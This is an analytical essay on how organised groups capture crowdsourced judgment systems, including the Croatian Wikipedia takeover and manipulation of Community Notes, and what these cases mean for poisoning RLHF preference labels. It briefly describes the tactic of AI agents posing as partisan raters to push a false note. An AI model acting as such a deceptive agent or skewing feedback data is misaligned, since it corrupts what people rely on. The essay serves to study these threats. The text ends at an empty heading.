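# Ideological capture of crowdsourced judgment systems and its lessons for AI feedback

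## How crowdsourced judgment works and what it means to capture it

A crowdsourced judgment system combines many people's separate ratings, edits or decisions into one result that others rely on. Wikipedia uses such a system to write articles, X to add explanatory notes to posts, Google to test its search results, and social networks to remove posts. AI companies also use one when they pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers those people prefer.

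Ideological capture happens when an organised group with a political cause gains lasting control over the output of a crowdsourced judgment system. Accusations of capture are common, but proof is much rarer, partly because of how these systems work. Older systems have had years to attract determined groups and build defences against them. AI feedback is newer and mostly private, so much of the evidence about what could go wrong with it comes from older systems.

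### From single judgments to a result

On Wikipedia the raters are volunteer editors, who judge mostly by editing. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, a change stands until somebody disputes or reverts it. Editors who disagree then argue on the article's talk page, and if that fails they can bring in outsiders through a request for comment, a structured public discussion. Whoever closes the discussion judges the arguments by Wikipedia's written policies rather than counting votes, and if no agreement emerges the old text usually stays. Administrators, experienced editors who can block accounts and delete pages, police conduct but do not rule on content. An elected Arbitration Committee issues binding decisions on behaviour, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity with legal control of the site, can override everyone. The consensus policy forbids sockpuppets, which are extra accounts one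 person uses to pose as several people, and canvassing, which is recruiting people to a discussion to sway its outcome.

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note needs at least five ratings before the system considers showing it, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). It also needs support from people who usually disagree with each other, a requirement called bridging. The scoring program estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings alone, then gives the note a helpfulness score, called the note intercept, that adjusts for those viewpoints. Applicants need a six-month-old account and a verified phone number. Newcomers start by rating notes and must earn a score set by Twitter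 before they can write their own. X told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the programme had 800,000 contributors. Meta has since built a similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Google pays outside contractors, about 14,000 according to its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2022), to judge its search results. Google says that they study a manual and pass a test on it before they start, and that they represent ordinary users in their region. In a typical task, a rater sees results for the same query from the current search engine and from a version under test, and judges how well each set answers the query. Google uses the ratings to decide whether a proposed change is an improvement, but they do not directly affect any page's ranking.

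In commercial content moderation, a social network writes rules about what users may post and hires people, often through outsourcing firms, to apply them. Software gives each moderator a queue of posts that users have reported or a filter has flagged. The moderator decides which rule, if any, a post breaks, and that single decision usually takes effect immediately. Auditors recheck a sample of decisions, and users can appeal. No formula combines the moderators' opinions about a post. The crowd's result is the sum of many separate decisions, so a shared slant would show up as a pattern across posts.

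An AI feedback pipeline is the whole path from rating instructions and raters to a trained AI's behaviour. The rater, generally a contractor or crowdworker, reads a prompt and two answers from a model and records which answer is better, producing a preference label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the three stages of the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then use the preference labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the labels directly.

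The reward model gives every answer a number, $r$. In the standard formula, which goes by the name Bradley–Terry, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A wins half the time when the gap is zero and about 73% of the time when it is 1. Training finds the numbers that best fit the labels.

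A modest skew in the labels can matter. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers about a tax proposal, A and B, and then a tenth of the labels start coming from people who always choose A. A's share rises to 55%, and the fitted gap between their scores goes from zero to about 0.2. The last stage of training then pushes the model towards the higher-scoring answer, by an amount that depends on the penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, a model that used to give the two answers equally often would in theory give A about 88% of the time.

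Collecting more labels does not necessarily make the result more accurate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that errors scattered around the right answer tend to average out as the data grows, but errors that lean in one direction do not, even if every rater works alone. They are writing about the effect of stressful working conditions on raters, which they present as an untested hypothesis, but the same statistical point applies to political bias.

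| | Wikipedia | Community Notes | Search-quality rating | Content moderation | AI feedback pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the raters are | Volunteer editors | Volunteer users of X | Contractors | Contractors and employees | Mostly contractors and crowdworkers |
| Paid? | Normally no | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identified? | By account name only | Phone number to X, alias to the public | To the employer | To the employer | To the employer; rater IDs often missing from the data |
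| Choose their items? | Yes | Mostly yes | No | Mostly no | Usually no |
| How judgments combine | Editing, then a reading of the arguments | Bridging score | Pooled results inform decisions on search changes | One decision per post, plus audits | Reward model fitted to the labels |
| What the public can inspect | Nearly every edit and discussion | Notes, ratings and scoring code | The manual | Rules and summary figures | Usually very little |
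| Who can overrule | Arbitration Committee on conduct; Wikimedia Foundation | Nobody edits notes, according to X, but X writes the scoring code | Google | The company | The company |

The systems that almost anyone can join also have records that almost anyone can read. X publishes the Community Notes data and code, and Wikipedia keeps a public history of its pages. Outsiders who suspect manipulation can check these records, but they usually have nothing similar to check for an AI company's raters. We should therefore expect to know of many more campaigns against Wikipedia than against AI feedback, even if the two were equally easy to manipulate.

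### Ten raters and a politician

On a hypothetical site, a hundred volunteers mark posts as fair or misleading. A post gets a warning label when most of its raters call it misleading. Ten of the volunteers dislike a certain politician, who posts an unemployment figure that is correct but flattering. Twenty volunteers happen to rate the post, including two of those ten.

At first the ten judge sincerely. They distrust the politician, so the missing context looks worse to them than it does to others, and the two who see the post call it misleading. This is *honest bias*, in which a rater's politics influence a judgment the rater sincerely holds. A third of the other eighteen agree with them, which makes eight votes out of twenty, and no label appears.

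Now suppose the ten privately think the post is fair but are ready to call it misleading anyway, each on their own initiative, to hurt the politician. This is *strategic misreporting*, which means giving a judgment one does not hold in order to change the result. The tally is still eight out of twenty, so the data are identical even though the motives are different.

Then the ten start a group chat. One of them shares a link to the post, and all ten rate it. *Coordination* means several raters agreeing, usually in private, on what to judge and how. The group's ten votes join six from the other eighteen raters, so sixteen of twenty-eight say "misleading" and the post gets the label. Ten sincere raters would produce the same label as ten liars, because the chat only changed how many of them rated the post. Under random assignment, the system chooses which items each rater judges, so the chat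 could not have sent all ten to the same post.

The site also has a five-member appeals panel, which hears complaints about labels and can suspend raters. Three of the ten win seats on it. They reject every appeal from the politician's side, regardless of the site's rules on evidence, and suspend volunteers who object. A few months later, the three can maintain control with little help from the other seven. This is *capture*, meaning lasting control of the system's output by an organised minority, contrary to the system's stated rules. It is also *governance capture*, because the group controls the posts and procedures used to make and enforce the rules.

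The definition is deliberately narrow. Capture requires lasting control, so a raid that moderators undo the next morning does not count. A majority that outvotes everyone else does not count either, even if it behaves unfairly. The definition also excludes a company that openly writes a political slant into its rating manual, because the slant is then one of the system's stated rules. That slant may harm people who rely on the results as much as capture would, but better checks on raters would not help them.

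The term "capture" comes from political economy. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) borrows it from research on state capture, in which a firm, interest group or other minority takes over a state's governing institutions for its own ends.

### Three places to attack

The ten raters targeted the individual judgments first and the people in charge later. Capture can also happen between those two levels, in the rule that combines the judgments.

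Changing a result through individual judgments requires enough participants, real or fake. Phone checks and account-age requirements make fake participants harder to create. The number an attacker needs depends on how many other people take part, and often few do. By 2019 more than 160,000 people had commented in English Wikipedia's debates over deleting articles, but 1,218 of them had written over half the comments. A small, persistent group can have a lot of influence in a system like that without breaking any rule, which is one reason heavy participation by like-minded people is poor evidence of a plot.

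The combining rule determines how much those extra voters affect the outcome. Sixteen votes out of twenty-eight win under majority rule, but they would probably fail under bridging because the extra support all comes from people who vote alike. Community Notes switched from majority rule to bridging in early March 2022 (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*), so the same ratings could produce different outcomes before and after the change. Anyone who can alter such a rule, or a threshold inside it, has more influence than a block of voters. On Wikipedia, the rule is partly one person's reading of the debate, so it matters who closes the discussion.

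A combining rule can also determine who gets to judge next time. Since September 2022, Community Notes has scored raters on whether their ratings match a note's eventual status, and has stopped people from writing new notes if at least three of their last five ended up as "Not Helpful". *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this consensus-based auditing. It removes careless contributors, but it could also help a group that controlled outcomes for a while, because opponents who disagreed with those outcomes would lose standing.

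The people who write and enforce the instructions have the most influence. In the best-documented case, a small group of administrators took over the Croatian Wikipedia and kept control for about a decade. Paid systems have no elected administrators, but someone still writes their manuals. Google's staff occasionally revise its manual, which is more than 170 pages long. In 2017, they added more detailed examples of misleading pages and hoaxes. A change to one paragraph reaches more than 10,000 raters and can shift their ratings even if they all judge honestly. Changing the instructions for an AI feedback pipeline can shift many judgments in the same way, but outsiders can seldom read those instructions.

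### What ratings can prove

The first two versions of the ten-rater story produced identical tallies, and real data has the same problem. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite several studies in which Community Notes contributors were more likely to challenge posts from the other political side and to rate their own side's notes as helpful. Both honest bias and strategic misreporting would produce this pattern. Coordination leaves more evidence, such as the same accounts reaching the same items within minutes of each other, but a popular news story can also send like-minded strangers to the same post at the same time.

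Researchers can learn more about misreporting when a rule change alters the incentive to misreport. Alimohammadi and colleagues studied the September 2022 rule, which gave raters a reason to side with the expected winner. They estimated raters' viewpoints before and after the change and found that the share in the minority camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among the 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched a rater's viewpoint and how the rater scored it dropped from 0.79 to 0.53. They conclude that people in the minority began to conform strategically, giving the ratings they expected to win.

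The strategic explanation is reasonable, but it rests on timing and not on anything visible in a single rating. Elon Musk took over Twitter that October, and the programme expanded beyond the United States in November, so the notes and the raters were changing too. Raters who had sincerely adopted the majority's idea of a good note would also have produced much the same pattern. To account for the influx, the team compared veterans with newcomers and found a small but statistically significant difference in how their viewpoint scores moved. This makes the strategic explanation more likely, but it doesn't show what any particular rater believed.

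Direct proof of intent or coordination tends to come from outside the ratings, such as leaked chat logs, a confession, or technical records that tie several accounts to one person. The platform holds most of those records, and the public can lose access to the ones it can see. English Wikipedia used to display the IP addresses of people who edited without logging in. Since November 2025, it has shown a temporary account name instead, according to *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025). The change protects editors' privacy, but it also removes a clue that amateur investigators could use.

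A biased result can have many causes besides capture. The pool of raters may lean one way because of who volunteers or who accepts the pay. The instructions or the available sources may also be lopsided. Kharazian and colleagues compared four Wikipedia editions that serve speakers of the closely related languages of Bosnia, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia. They found nationalist bias and revisionist history in all four, to varying degrees, but only in the Croatian edition did a group take control of how decisions were made, disputes were settled and members were held to account. Someone who read only the articles would have found bias in every edition and could not have told from that alone which one had been captured.

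Conversely, a captured system can look like one that has reached consensus, because the remaining judgments agree once the objectors have gone. The Croatian group, for example, reverted, blocked and banned editors who objected.

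## The main views on how easily such systems are captured

Experts still disagree about how easily an organised group can take over these systems, because a captured system can look like one that has reached agreement. Some trust open systems to correct themselves, while others expect small, determined groups to win. A third group thinks raters matter less than whoever writes their instructions. One can also argue that the older systems tell us little about AI.

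### Open systems correct themselves

Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, thinks it is much harder to manipulate than people suppose. He argues in *Wikipedia, Ref-Working, and the Battle Over Reality* (DiResta, Wales and Patja, 2025) that an attacker on social media can drown out everyone else with 10,000 bots that say similar things. He says this would fail on Wikipedia because numbers alone do not settle disputes there. If a hundred strangers turn up with the same opinion, editors are likely to block them all.

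Wales once sat beside a magazine editor at a dinner in Russia who said he could get what he wanted into Wikipedia by paying a few Wikipedians a hundred dollars each. Wales doubted it, because other Wikipedians would notice odd claims with no source. The money would only buy a place in the discussion, which anyone can have for free. Wales pointed out that the magazine was a much easier target, because its editor could print whatever he liked and the government could dictate what he printed.

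He accepts that sockpuppets exist, but he thinks most belong to lone trolls rather than governments. He also admits that English-speaking editors might struggle to judge news sites in Thailand. "You can't be naïve about it," he told Georgetown University, though he thinks trusting people also encourages them to behave well. He rejects the claim that left-wing activists have taken over Wikipedia, and he thinks repeating it could help make it true, because thoughtful conservatives would expect to be unwelcome and the activists would think they belong there.

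Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first months, defends its canvassing rules in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). She argues that recruiting allies on other sites is harmful because it fills a discussion with one side's supporters and because other editors cannot monitor it. On Wikipedia, editors can search one another's histories for bias or conflicts of interest. Gustafson concedes that less popular articles get patchy attention, and she has recently repaired slanted ones on subjects from AI regulation to Balkan politicians. But she thinks the rules are sound and that applying them takes a lot of skill and patience.

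The Community Notes team relies more on its scoring formula. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a November 2024 interview, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues say that bridging gives the system a "natural manipulation resistance". They also think raters have a reason to be sincere, because their ratings help decide which notes appear. Outsiders can rerun the scoring with the published code and data, and the team says it has no button to promote or demote a note.

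Jay Baxter and Keith Coleman, two of the system's builders, made a fuller case at TED (2026). Baxter said that political division improves the notes, because someone inclined to reject a note will check it closely before calling it helpful. He acknowledged that people are always trying to game the system and that incorrect notes sometimes appear. But he said incorrect notes are rare enough to attract attention, which brings in new raters who mark them unhelpful until they disappear. He also listed defences against more sophisticated attacks, such as phone checks and comparing volunteers' ratings with those of a random sample.

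### Small, organised groups win

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, agrees that its editors do not settle disputes by counting votes, but he thinks this lets insiders win. In *Nine Theses*, he argues that the outcome ultimately depends on which side has the most senior editors and administrators. He says the winners declare that their arguments fit the policies and call the result a consensus. Administrators can then block people who keep objecting, and Sanger says they too often do so to enforce ideological conformity. He describes the favoured outlook as "globalist", academic, secular and progressive.

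In *Adopt a legislative process*, Sanger explains how this happened using the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that every organisation splits into a minority who direct and a majority who follow. Sanger guesses that between 600 and a few thousand accounts have real influence on Wikipedia. The people behind them are comfortable with the current arrangement, and Wikipedia has no legislature in which other editors could outvote them. He therefore expects any change to come from outside pressure or from ordinary editors who have so far kept quiet.

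Sanger also finds some hope in these small numbers. In Blaze Media's *How do you solve a problem like Wikipedia?*, he writes that even a dozen new editors could make a difference, and he urges people who feel shut out to join. According to Bandler's (2026) *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, Wikipedia banned him in June 2026 for canvassing on behalf of a project to attract such people. Sanger denies the charge and blames a "mob", while Gustafson sees the ban as a proper application of the rules.

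The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, thinks Wikipedia's defences are too weak. Its report *Editing for Hate* accuses at least 30 editors of working together to slant articles against Israel. The report counts only 840 administrators and 15 arbitrators on a site with millions of users. Editors need 500 edits before they can work on protected pages about the conflict, but the ADL says some reach that number with hundreds of trivial changes. It also says that people who report suspicious editors risk harassment, and that the accused editors abuse the reporting system themselves. By its count, one of them filed more than 5,000 reports against other editors.

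Sanger and the ADL propose nearly opposite fixes for Wikipedia. Sanger wants fewer and shorter blocks, and he would loosen the rule against organising outside the site because he believes insiders already ignore it. The ADL wants Wikipedia to do far more to stop coordinated editing. But they agree that a small, determined group can defeat a much larger one with less time to spare.

People on different political sides hold this view. Sanger speaks up for conservatives and libertarians, and for Hindus and Israelis who feel excluded. The ADL's examples include an apparent campaign to insert a Polish nationalist account of the Holocaust. On Community Notes, the publication Indicator investigated five pro-Conservative accounts that voted against 97% of the corrective notes on posts they wanted to protect. Many of those notes later lost their helpful rating, and Indicator suggested that even a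 small group can be "relatively effective". Other people also voted, so the five accounts may not have caused all of those reversals.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, reach a similar conclusion without reference to any particular cause. They ran simulated ratings through X's published code and found that a minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. The filter for removing bad raters failed when they made up about 12% of all raters, because by then they had shifted the consensus the filter used to judge them. Sanger thinks Wikipedia has much the same problem, with the dominant side deciding who counts as a troublemaker.

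### Instructions matter more than raters

Both of these views give raters a lot of power over the result. By contrast, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, found that the interests and priorities of people above the workers profoundly affected the labels. They spent several weeks at two companies whose workers label images for machine learning. People above the workers imposed arbitrary categories, and the companies mostly treated this as normal. Earlier researchers had largely blamed biased labels on the workers' own subjectivity. Parmar, Mishra, Geva and Baral (2022) make a similar claim in their title, *Don't Blame the Annotator: Bias Already Starts in the Annotation Instructions*.

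The same argument would apply to a politically slanted sentence in a rating manual, which reaches every rater at once. Hiring equal numbers of liberals and conservatives would not solve the problem, because both groups would be applying the same sentence. The owner also does not need to recruit allies or hide behind sockpuppets.

Wales's story about the magazine supports this argument, since its editor could control it from the top. Community Notes is a less obvious example. Its team may be unable to change the status of an individual note, but it chose the formula that decides which notes appear, and Baxter and colleagues say they can take the whole system down.

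Research on content moderation offers partial support. In *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?*, written for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, Macpherson (2025) reviewed eight years of research and found little evidence that social networks remove conservatives' posts because of their politics. She says that where conservatives do lose more posts, it is because they break the rules more often. She thinks unfair treatment of marginalised groups may come from how companies write their policies or from faulty automated systems. Neither explanation depends much on the politics of individual moderators.

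Her review also shows how much depends on who sets the standard. During the pandemic, most platforms relied on authorities such as the World Health Organization, and users who contradicted them could be breaking the rules. A moderator could apply such a policy without bias and still remove far more posts from one side. Checking the moderators' work would not show whether the policy itself was fair.

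If this view is right, a minority of raters capturing the system is a smaller danger than its owner openly changing the rules. The evidence from image labelling does not settle this, because party loyalty often has little to do with how someone labels a picture. Raters may have more influence when the question is political.

### AI feedback is too different to compare

A contractor who compares two AI answers usually cannot choose the question and sees no immediate effect on the model, whereas a Wikipedia editor can pick a page, change it and see the result at once. Random assignment would make it hard for allied contractors to get assigned the same comparison, and even a successful group would influence the AI only indirectly, through the reward model.

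The company also has powers that Wikipedia's volunteers lack. It can throw out suspicious labels and collect new ones, or test the finished model and decide not to release it. Its raters cannot win elections or become administrators, so they could not repeat what happened on the Croatian Wikipedia. An activist who changed a few labels might never find out whether this affected the model.

On this argument, the older systems' successes are no more informative than their failures. Wikipedia's defences depend on volunteers who read the public record and care enough to complain. Bridging depends on a history of ratings that shows who usually disagrees with whom. An AI company may have neither. If so, it could not simply copy those defences, even if they had worked perfectly elsewhere.

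But the two kinds of system are starting to overlap. Coleman told TED about a new Community Notes feature in which an AI drafts a note and people suggest corrections, which can be used to train the AI. Baxter described a related method, "reinforcement learning from community feedback", which would train a model to write notes that simulated raters who usually disagree would find helpful. If an AI learned from Community Notes, a group that manipulated the notes could also affect the AI.

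### Where the views disagree

Estimates of how small a minority can capture such a system vary partly because they measure different things. Indicator counted five accounts, the ADL counted 30 editors, and Truong and colleagues give a percentage of all raters. Five per cent of the 800,000 contributors that X reports would be 40,000 people. But only some contributors rate any given note, so a far smaller group could make up 5% of a note's raters if all its members rated that note. To compare cases, we need to know how many people took part in the decision that the group wanted to change, and how long the change lasted.

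People also disagree about whether sanctions and entry barriers work. Defenders say that entry barriers keep out fake accounts and sanctions remove cheaters. Critics reply that a committed group will put up with an entry requirement that discourages casual newcomers, and that whoever controls the sanctions will use them against opponents. The record should show how long offenders operated before anyone stopped them, whether they came back under other names, and whether both sides received the same punishment for the same conduct.

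The two sides may disagree about bridging less than they seem to, and both could be right. Baxter said that a crowd with one viewpoint could not get an incorrect note displayed. Truong and colleagues worry mainly about attackers hiding correct notes, which should be easier because attackers only have to disrupt an agreement, not create one.

Bridging is harder to rely on when raters misrepresent their views. Baxter and colleagues think that raters have a reason to be sincere, but Alimohammadi and colleagues found signs that some began to conform once X scored them on matching the outcome. Audrey Tang, who hosted the TED conversation, raised the possibility that 5,000 AI agents, some posing as left-wing and some as right-wing, could behave normally until an election and then all agree on a false correction. It is also uncertain how reliably later raters fix mistakes. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs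 (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, point out that researchers know little about how ratings change after X displays a note. Late votes could remove correct notes as well as wrong ones.

Paid and supervised raters might be safer from capture than volunteers, because their employer has more control over them. But that control also makes it easier for a biased employer to get biased results. It would help to know how often supervised raters have organised, and how closely they follow instructions that conflict with their own politics.

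AI feedback may lack the conditions that made the older defences work. Wikipedia and Community Notes rely on a record that opponents can read, opponents who bother to read it, and a way to undo the damage. An AI company can undo damage by discarding labels and retraining the model, but it is much less clear who would notice the damage.

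## How small groups took over whole Wikipedia editions

Editors complained about the Croatian Wikipedia for about thirteen years before volunteers banned the administrator who led the group running it. They could see the damage, but the group held the posts that editors would normally use to repair it. The Chinese and Russian editions have faced similar accusations, but outsiders can check far less of what happened there.

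Each language edition largely governs itself. Its editors write their own policies and choose their own administrators. *Bureaucrats* can appoint and remove administrators. *Checkusers* can see technical data about accounts, such as IP addresses, which helps them tell when one person is running several accounts. *Stewards* are elected volunteers with powers across all editions. The Wikimedia Foundation also sits above the editions, but its staff rarely intervene in local affairs.

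### How the Croatian group gained control

The Croatian edition opened in 2003. Its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. Kharazian and colleagues, who withhold the administrators' usernames, heard most about two of them. One editor remembered the first as someone who wanted to "rule Wikipedia". A founder of the Serbian edition said this person cared more about holding a core group together than about writing an encyclopedia, and was for a time practically the only active bureaucrat. People who wanted a senior post had to be on good terms with that group.

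A steward who had worked on several misconduct cases described the second administrator as the centre of a "personality cult". This administrator set up private channels, mostly on Discord and Telegram, and installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. The steward said one of these checkusers later fabricated data to clear the second administrator during an abuse investigation. Only one witness describes the forgery, but the appointments alone would have made the group's sockpuppets hard to stop from inside, because the checkusers responsible for detecting fake accounts owed their posts to the group.

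The group settled its positions in private, then presented them to everyone else as if they were unanimous. Its members used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections. In *Croatian Wikipedia*, Smallbones reports that an editor who helped expose the leading administrator, known as Kubura, said Kubura had an "army of socks".

Editors who opposed the group risked being blocked, and many left. The Croatian edition had no written policy on when to block people, so administrators could improvise. One interviewee told Kharazian and colleagues that an administrator had cited a rule against hate speech to block an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias. Another said that administrators watched the log of recent changes and repeatedly deleted edits on LGBT subjects over small faults in language or style.

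With few opponents remaining, the group could rewrite articles about history. The Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state, ran Jasenovac, the third-largest concentration camp in Europe during the Second World War. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian article called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish articles called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave professional historians' figures for the number of victims the same weight as much lower figures from known denialists. Elsewhere, the group played down United Nations war crimes convictions of Croatians who fought in the 1990s.

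Wales's confidence in Wikipedia depends on other editors noticing bad edits and fixing them. Croatian editors did notice, but administrators could block them for objecting. This is much closer to Sanger's picture of insiders who win by controlling the sanctions. His advice to recruit a dozen new editors would probably have failed here, since the administrators could have blocked them too.

### How outsiders ended it

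Editors were complaining about Croatian Wikipedia by about 2007, and the press was by 2010. In 2013, Croatia's education minister urged students not to use the site, and volunteers opened a request for comment on Meta-Wiki, where people from all the editions discuss shared problems. The volunteers documented far-right propaganda, but the group stayed in power. In November 2020, a separate request for comment led to a global ban on Kubura, which shut him out of every Wikimedia site.

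The Wikimedia Foundation began planning an inquiry while volunteers were still debating the ban. It hired an outside expert, a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian who has remained anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment. The expert started work in February 2021, and the Foundation's 61-page *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment Final Report EN* appeared that June. The expert concluded that a group had held de facto control of the edition from 2011 to 2020. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the finding that the group's members seemed to be "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

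Press accounts often credit the Foundation with ending the takeover. The Record wrote that the Foundation had banned Kubura after an investigation, but the ban came seven months before the assessment that officially diagnosed the takeover. Kharazian and colleagues say that volunteers did most of the work of removing the administrators. Smallbones agrees, and wrote that volunteers had been trying for ten years with little help from the Foundation.

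The expert also criticized Wikipedia's wider governance. Volunteers had reported the problem on Meta-Wiki, as they were supposed to, but the process had failed for years and they had no adequate alternative. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks". He was referring mainly to the decision to create separate Wikipedias for speakers who can all understand one another.

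The expert thought this decision had let editors sort themselves by political outlook. Croatian nationalists gathered in one place and no longer had to reach agreement with people who would have challenged them. The expert therefore recommended that the related editions choose their administrators jointly and consider merging. The editions were still separate in April 2026.

### Why the Serbian edition did not fall

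Separation cannot be the whole explanation, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions split off too. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022 to find out what else was different. Five worked mainly on the Croatian edition, four worked mainly on the Serbian, five had roles across several editions, and one edited English Wikipedia. The interviews averaged 67 minutes, and the team based its explanation on recurring themes.

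One factor was the *value of the target*. The Croatian and Serbian editions offered nationalists a large audience that cared about national history. The Bosnian edition had fewer readers. The Serbo-Croatian edition had little national appeal, and one interviewee called it a place for "outcasts".

| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month | Devices reading it per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
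| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |

*The editor and device figures are averages since 2016, from Kharazian and colleagues.*

Another factor was that leadership posts were open early on. One of the Serbian edition's founders gave administrator rights to anyone who edited for a month, and bureaucrat rights after two. This brought in a politically mixed group. One Serbian editor remembered a roughly even split between liberals and right-wingers, and another said that no clan ever had the upper hand.

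The last factor was *informal personal rule*, which took the place of written procedures in the Croatian edition. As late as June 2021, its page on administrators did not explain how to remove one. The Serbian edition had rules for blocking people and for removing administrators who abused their powers. To vote in its administrator elections, an account had to be at least three months old and have made a certain number of recent edits, which made sockpuppets harder to use. Serbia also had a Wikimedia chapter, a legal non-profit that brought outside scrutiny.

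Kharazian and colleagues conclude that capture is most likely when all three conditions are present. A valuable edition with only one of the two organisational weaknesses should face a moderate risk, but none of the four editions clearly tests that prediction. The Croatian edition had both weaknesses and the Serbian edition had neither, so comparing them cannot show how much either openness or written rules would help on its own.

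The missing blocking policy could also be a result of the takeover as well as a cause, because a group that benefits from vague rules has little reason to write clearer ones. The interviewees already knew the outcome, and some were recalling events from more than fifteen years earlier. Much of the account of the first Croatian leader's motives comes from a founder of the rival Serbian edition. The team contacted two former Croatian administrators who reportedly played key roles, but neither replied. None of the three researchers spoke the languages fluently, but they read machine translations of relevant discussions and found the same themes.

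The Serbian edition may have had more active editors partly because more people speak Serbian. About 7.3 million people speak Serbian as their mother tongue and 4.9 million speak Croatian, so the Serbian edition had roughly 44 active editors per million speakers and the Croatian had 37. If Croatian speakers had edited at the Serbian rate, their edition would have had about 213 active editors, still far fewer than the Serbian edition's 318. Population therefore accounts for around three-quarters of the gap, and the hostile atmosphere could account for some of the rest. Having fewer editors leaves fewer people to resist a takeover, but a small community is not enough to cause one, since the Bosnian edition was much smaller and escaped.

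Evidence from outside the study gives the explanation some support. Editors of the Azerbaijani Wikipedia reported a similar combination of abusive blocks, sockpuppets and decisions in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups. They also linked these practices to revisionist articles about the Armenian Genocide. Their request for comment closed in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator, but a steward acknowledged that the deeper problems remained.

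The Serbian edition has since become a harder case to judge. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that the Foundation globally banned at least six of the edition's administrators and most active editors on 30 March 2026. Serbian magazines had accused the site of nationalist bias and of favouring the government in articles about anti-corruption protests. The Foundation gave no public reasons for the bans. An experienced Serbian editor said that the six included both supporters and opponents of the government and did not appear to work as a group.

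If that editor is right, the bans may have had nothing to do with capture. If the Foundation did find a coordinated group, the Serbian defences were weaker than Kharazian and colleagues thought, or had weakened since their interviews. Either way, the edition resisted capture in the 2010s but still ran into serious trouble later.

### The Chinese and Russian cases

In September 2021, the Foundation banned seven users from mainland China and removed administrator access or other privileges from 12 more. It also warned 12 users about canvassing in elections. Maggie Dennis, a Foundation vice president, said an investigation had found "infiltration" of elected bodies and of roles with access to personal information, according to the Hong Kong news site HKFP. She said some users had been physically harmed but gave no details.

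The sanctions and the Foundation's stated reasons for them are documented, but what the banned users did is less certain. HKFP had reported in July that someone in a chat group of mainland editors suggested reporting Hong Kong users to the city's national security police. The message appeared under the name of a user whom the Foundation later banned, but the original owner of that name denied involvement. The mainland group, which had almost 300 members, called the allegations unsupported and said the banned users had no chance to reply. It compared the claims about elections to conspiracy theories about vote-rigging in the United States.

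According to later reports, the banned administrators had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint. But no public study of the Chinese articles provides evidence comparable to that on Jasenovac, and nobody has shown that the group controlled the edition's output for a sustained period. Dennis talked about preventing community "capture" in future elections. It is safer to call this an alleged attempt at governance capture, which the Foundation considered serious enough to stop.

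The evidence on the Russian edition is weaker still. Much of it comes from one longtime editor, whom The Insider's *Wiki Wars* calls Andrei to protect his identity. He says that supporters of Vladimir Putin dominated the edition from about 2014 and drove out pro-Ukrainian authors. The edition's arbitration committee, an elected panel similar to English Wikipedia's, did nothing to stop them. The Insider adds that members of the group sat on the committee.

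In 2021 the Foundation banned the editor A.Vajrapani, whom The Insider describes as the group's leader. The Insider also reports that the Foundation stopped an attempt to interfere in the committee's elections later that year. Andrei believes that people loyal to the Kremlin were trying to take over the edition, and says their backer exposed them by boasting to the press. The ban does not prove his account of the previous seven years. The Insider also credits the Foundation with removing the Croatian administrators, so its account of who did what in Russia deserves some caution.

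According to Andrei, exposing the group left opponents of the war in the majority when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Otherwise, he thinks, the article about the invasion might have used the Russian government's term, "special military operation".

Russia is now threatening to ban the Wikimedia Foundation. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026) reports that prosecutors accused the Foundation in November 2026 of trying to destabilise the country, without providing evidence. A ban would block its websites and put Russians who deal with it at legal risk, even if they live abroad. That could drive away the editors most willing to contradict the government, without anyone having to win a seat on the committee.

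### What stopped these groups, and how long it took

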